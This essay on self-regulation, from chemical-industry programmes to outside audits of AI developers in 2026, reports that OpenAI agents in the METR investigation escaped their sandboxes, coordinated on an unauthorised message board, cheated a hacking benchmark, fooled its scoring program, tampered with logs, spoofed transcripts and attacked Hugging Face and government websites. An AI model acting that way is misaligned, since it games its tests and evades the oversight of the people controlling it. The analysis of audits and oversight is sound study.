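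Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test relied on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did, as membership grew only from 130 to 160. They were therefore fairly confident that the programme hadn't made its members improve faster than other companies, but cautious about claiming that it had slowed them down.

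The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only the comparison with non-members showed that this might have happened without Responsible Care. A before-and-after comparison of the same companies would have made Responsible Care look like a success, and the association could truthfully have pointed to a large improvement since the programme began.

The comparison could also understate what the programme achieved. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to them. If it put pressure on the whole industry, its benefits wouldn't appear as a difference between members and non-members. Companies also supplied their own emissions figures, and the Gujarat results show how misleading such figures can be. Members may have reported more carefully than non-members, which would have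 made them look dirtier. The codes also covered matters that emissions don't measure, such as worker safety and emergency planning.

The industry later changed Responsible Care. The programme's defenders replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaigners, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The results for 1987 to 1996 therefore shouldn't count against the later version of Responsible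 Care, but the added verification doesn't prove that pollution fell faster.

King and Lenox's comparison would be hard to repeat for AI safety frameworks, under which companies also largely judge their own progress. A researcher would need a measure of danger that all developers reported in the same way, and many more developers than the twelve whose frameworks METR compared.

### Which promises companies keep

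Some signs of whether a company will keep its promises are visible in advance. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

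Surveillance helped while threats didn't, plausibly because a company under threat makes promises to get the regulator to leave and then has little reason to keep them. Frequent inspections give the company a continuing reason to do what it promised.

Companies that volunteer without being threatened may follow through because they are more conscientious, not because there was no threat. An outsider can still use the circumstances of a promise to predict whether it will last, but a regulator deciding whether to threaten anyone needs to know which explanation is right. Conscientiousness is a less likely explanation for the surveillance result, because regulators usually watch the companies they trust least.

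Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. They found that past offenders, the companies that most need to change, were the least likely to do what they promised, which is a particular problem for voluntary schemes. Responsible Care had a similar problem because it attracted companies that polluted more than their peers.

### Indicators of real control

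An indicator of real control is strong if a nominal programme would seldom show it. Most indicators weaken once an organisation knows that outsiders look for them. For example, a company that expects outsiders to count refusals can arrange a few harmless ones. The grades below are judgements based on the evidence above, and each table runs from weakest to strongest.

Outsiders can often see the following without the organisation's help:

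| Indicator | Strength | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A published policy and a named safety officer | Very weak | The company can have both without giving anyone the power to stop work |
| A long run of approvals | Very weak either way | Teams may withdraw weak proposals early, or reviewers may have given up objecting |
| A clean report from an auditor whom the company chose and paid | Weak | The auditor wants to keep the client, and the company may know the date of the visit |
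| A dated, measurable promise that the company kept | Moderate | The company can promise only what it was going to do anyway |
| A costly delay or withdrawal for stated safety reasons | Moderate | The product may have been late or unsellable for other reasons |
| Good results from a measurer whom somebody else chose, paid and checked | Strong for the danger measured | The measure may miss rare disasters, and good results don't show whether the safety staff caused them |

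These usually require internal records or the cooperation of staff:

| Indicator | Strength | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money and a reporting line outside the units under review | Moderate | The budget may pay for paperwork, and a sympathetic boss may leave |
| Confidential accounts from both safety and product staff | Moderate | Those who talk may be unusually angry or loyal |
| A log in which objections regularly changed decisions | Fairly strong | Reviewers can collect easy wins and leave the serious disputes out of the log |
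| Early drafts that teams changed or withdrew after safety staff raised concerns | Fairly strong | Teams can add an obvious fault in order to remove it later, or settle the real questions by phone |
| A documented case in which a powerful executive wanted to go ahead and the safety staff prevailed | Strong | Such cases are rare, and one may reflect the standing of a person who has since left |

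## What outside checks of AI developers have found

Most of the stronger signs of real control are in records that only the developer holds, so the value of an outside check depends largely on how much access the assessor gets. Some researchers have worked only from what AI companies publish, while others have spent days in a company's offices. In November 2026, California went to court, where a state can demand documents that a company would prefer not to share.

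### Scores for the White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting unreleased model weights and empowering trust and safety teams. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the evidence that they had kept their commitments.

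The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. A vague term such as "empowered" may also leave a company unsure what it promised.

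The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. Protection of model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The paper's results section gives that average as 22.9 percent, but the other five companies scored at most 66.7 percent, so it can't be higher than 20.8.

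The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. A score of 53 percent therefore doesn't mean that they broke nearly half their promises. Some scores were also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

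The indicator for empowering trust and safety teams comes close to measuring real control. To meet it, a company had to name its team and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, did so. Wang and colleagues credited them for making safety assessments part of the pre-launch process and for authorising staff to block malicious users. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, but not this one. By contrast, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models.

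That is roughly what we would expect if companies adopted safety programmes to gain legitimacy. But OpenAI's missing point is weak evidence that its safety staff lacked power, because companies of all kinds seldom publish who can overrule whom.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' usual business practices already suited the commitments. They recommend that companies make a promise and then, perhaps six months later, report what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

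### Safeguards on models that only employees use

A developer can protect the public version of a model while its own researchers use a version without the same safeguards. In 2026, an organisation called Guidelight AI Standards assessed how ready Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were for a model that tries to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, it looked for public evidence of four things:

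- how well the company logs and monitors its internal systems
- whether it stops a system after a series of violations
- whether it brings in independent auditors
- whether it has a containment plan

A containment plan sets out which permissions staff will remove from such a model, who may keep working with it, and when staff must shut it down. Guidelight found that most of the five companies had neither published nor demonstrated one. OpenAI did best overall, and Anthropic and Meta did worst.

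A study of public documents can't distinguish a company with an unpublished plan from one with no plan, as the companies' replies show. A Google spokesperson said the report didn't reflect all of the company's safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan. OpenAI said it had, and had already used, a procedure for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work and shutting it down. Meta wouldn't say whether it had an internal plan and pointed to its existing system for assessing risks. Secrecy is a weak excuse for not answering, since a company can confirm that it has a plan without publishing the details.

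Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, offered a legal explanation for the silence. If a company breaks a very specific published promise, it may face a lawsuit for deceptive advertising.

The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They had written a paper with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they probably knew more about the companies than most outsiders. Their statement fits what happened at OpenAI in July, but it is too general to show how often this happens or which companies are the worst.

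OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, came first in both rankings. The rankings may still be fair measures of what companies disclose, but they aren't a good guide to which safeguards are switched on during a test.

### Traces on other people's computers

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a failure without the developer's help, because its models have left traces on other organisations' systems. In September 2026, the research lab Transluce reported from its own investigation that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that OpenAI confirmed this and added that its agents had also meddled with the sites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said none of these incidents was a breach.

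That same week, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked the national healthcare database. He complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

Such evidence has a great advantage over a company's own reports, because the developer can't choose what a government department records on its own servers. But it covers only models that escaped and that somebody recognised. It also doesn't show whether anyone at the company had warned about the danger and, if so, who ignored the warning.

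According to Common Dreams, Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These ranged from agents setting up message boards to agents hijacking websites, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm the models did or could have done.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to understand why the agents had behaved as they did. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations are non-profits that study AI safety. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers spent a total of six days there.

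OpenAI had been running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in separate sandboxes (isolated software environments), but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days on ways to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that the investigators concluded they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

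The investigators found this because they had access to the agents' messages and transcripts, which gave them evidence of motive as well as damage. A study of published documents could not have found it.

The three investigators also had too much to read, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If all three had spent six eight-hour days doing nothing else, they would have had about 7 seconds for each message. They therefore used AI models similar to the ones under investigation to help with the analysis. Wijk said that the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so auditors of AI agents have to worry that the agents, as well as the company,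 may have falsified the records.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and, according to The Indian Express, limited its scope to the week of the attack. Redwood's version of the report gives a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI had defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators may therefore have seen some earlier material, but neither period goes back to the start of the trouble.

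Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company's models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. The test that led to the attack was still running six weeks later. In its own report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Those six weeks matter most for judging whether OpenAI's safety staff had real control. Somebody saw that the models had got out. That person may have told the safety staff, who may have asked for a halt and been overruled, which would suggest that the programme lacked power. Or the warning may never have reached anyone who could stop the tests, in which case the problem would seem to be a lack of information. METR's investigation couldn't establish which happened, even with a few more weeks of transcripts, because it covered the agents'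 behaviour rather than the managers' decisions.

OpenAI could redact the report before publication. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is more useful than the usual unexplained redactions, because readers learn whether the gaps matter. But it can cover only material the investigators saw.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has after an accident. OpenAI's defence was that it had invited METR's researchers in. It didn't have to, and they published 91 pages containing much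 that could embarrass the company. If METR had insisted on reading the executives' messages, there might have been no investigation.

METR has since described what a fuller investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would first establish the facts of the case, such as which safeguards were active and whether agents had deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

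### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal models, records or staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to a programme of embedded assessors, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The article also reports that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the programme and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

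Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether selected models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
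- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers debug and align them, and will also publish what it finds.

OpenAI says that, depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They may also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. Apollo will see behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged and records of interventions. If those records include what staff did after each warning, they could be the best outside evidence so far of whether warnings at OpenAI change anything.

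Several safety researchers said this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

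That last condition is a serious weakness. An engineer who thinks her manager has buried a test result may be the only person who knows the result exists, and she is unlikely to tell an assessor who must then tell the company.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. If they learn something informally, they can use an established process to get a statement about it from the company. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to be careful. Slack contains trade secrets and private conversations, and employees who knew an outsider was reading it might move frank discussions to their phones.

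How much the restrictions matter depends on the question. An assessor with checkpoints and code but no access to Slack could still test whether a model can sabotage its training. She would need messages, minutes and frank conversations to find out whether an executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Judging from their published tasks, the four organisations will mostly study models and tests. Even if they do this very well, outsiders may still not know who decides on a release.

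Their independence also has limits. OpenAI chose them and will redact confidential information before they publish. It describes the agreements as a first phase with more to follow, which gives each organisation a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The Gujarat auditors were in a similar position when factories could choose a different firm the following year. Having four organisations rather than one probably helps, because a lenient report would look odd beside a harsh one on the same subject. Apollo and METR will both study how OpenAI detects misbehaviour, so some comparison may be possible. A better check would be to give two of the organisations the same model without telling either what the other had found.

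Less is known about Anthropic's programme, although Anthropic made its pledge first. According to Common Dreams, Axios reported in late September that Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. That is a step towards the pledge, but hiring an organisation to review past behaviour is not the same as giving its staff continuing access. The same questions about approved employees and redaction will apply to Anthropic.

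### The dismissal of METR's contact

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When the company announced the programme in November, Korbak called Altman's words about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

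Korbak knew the arrangements from the inside, but he had also just lost his job, so his account may be biased. The restrictions Apollo described support his claim that the access is narrower than Altman promised, but they don't show that OpenAI dismissed him for helping the evaluators.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to assess. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, is very critical of the company but describes it as "feeling forced" to dismiss the three, which suggests that OpenAI believed it had grounds. A company may have to dismiss someone who breaks its rules, even if that person is also the outsiders' best contact. In its announcements about the programme, OpenAI presents the restrictions as a starting point rather than a retreat.

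Whatever the reason, the dismissal could make outside assessments harder. When a company has thousands of logs, assessors need somebody to tell them which ones exist and which are misleading. If that person leaves, the assessors may keep the same rights but find much less. The successor also knows what happened to the last contact and may volunteer less information. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the company to tell the assessor why a contact has left, and by letting the assessor speak to the former contact without asking permission.

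### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's assurances about safety were deceptive. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro reports.

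No court has tested these allegations. Even if California proves every incident, it will still have to connect them to what OpenAI told the public, because a company can have 80 accidents and still describe its safety work honestly. The strongest evidence of deception would be an assurance that OpenAI gave while its staff knew it was false, so the timing of internal warnings matters, including the one in late May.

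How much weight the number 80 deserves also depends on how many of the 80 resemble the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosures in September ranged from agents that interfered with government websites to 53 cases in which images uploaded by ChatGPT users had leaked. The leaks were serious privacy failures, but they weren't obviously a loss of control over a model.

In September, before the lawsuit, OpenAI responded to criticism of its record by saying it had committed to a much broader review of what its models had done in training and evaluation, and to being transparent about the findings. It expected the review to take months because it had to assess each case. The broader review is a reasonable explanation for the growing list of incidents, since a company that searches harder will find more, but it doesn't explain why anyone was slow to act on the earliest signs.

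Through the lawsuit, California could get evidence that METR couldn't. In an American civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California could ask who learned in May that the models had reached the internet, what those people recommended, and who decided to carry on. It could also ask for the SAG's unpublished recommendations.

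But litigation is slow, and the parties may settle before the public sees any of this. Courts can also keep commercially sensitive documents secret. The state's lawyers are looking for proof of a violation, so they have little reason to collect cases in which OpenAI's safety staff delayed a release. OpenAI has good reason to present such cases, so a trial might produce the first detailed evidence on both sides.

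Given Li's point about deceptive advertising, other developers that fear a similar lawsuit could keep their promises more carefully, or publish fewer of them.

### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

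The external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check whether anyone kept them. An auditor's report would at least replace some of the guesswork in studies like the one by Wang and colleagues. Its usefulness will depend on who picks the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to examine.

In its November announcement, OpenAI said that the embedded assessors supported its commitments under the accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI has thus already begun to define what counts as independent. Similarly, Edelman found that American employers' own measures came to define what employment law required. If the other signatories copy OpenAI's programme, "independent" could normally come to describe an assessor who works from a list of approved employees. OpenAI hopes to establish best practices for the industry,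 which makes this more likely, whether or not the company intends it.

Illinois's audit law makes audits compulsory, which a voluntary accord can't do. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and they were unreliable, so the value of the Illinois law will depend on who assigns the auditors, where their fees come from and whether anyone repeats their measurements.

### Who controls each check

The table compares the main checks by how much influence the developer has over them.

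| Check | Who chose the assessor | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from public documents | The researchers | Not necessarily anyone in the industry | The researchers, though companies can publish less | The researchers |
| METR's investigation in August 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody; noze reports that the work was unpaid | OpenAI, which controlled access | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
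| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Unclear | Presumably OpenAI | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions |
| California's lawsuit | The attorney general | The state | The attorney general or the court | The court, for evidence it keeps secret |

Developers have the least influence over the checks in the top and bottom rows of the table. Researchers who use public documents need nobody's permission, but they see only what companies choose to disclose. The state can demand what companies withhold, but a lawsuit usually begins after something has gone wrong. METR and the embedded assessors can look inside a company earlier, but only on the company's terms.

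METR wasn't paid for its work in August, so it had no fee to lose, which may partly explain why its report was so frank. But it needs access to advanced models to study them, and OpenAI could decline to invite it back. A non-profit that works unpaid may also be unable to send more than three people for six days. A central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment could help with both problems. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their size. Random assignment may be impractical because so few organisations can examine advanced AI models, but a body outside the industry could choose the assessors and decide which redactions were justified.
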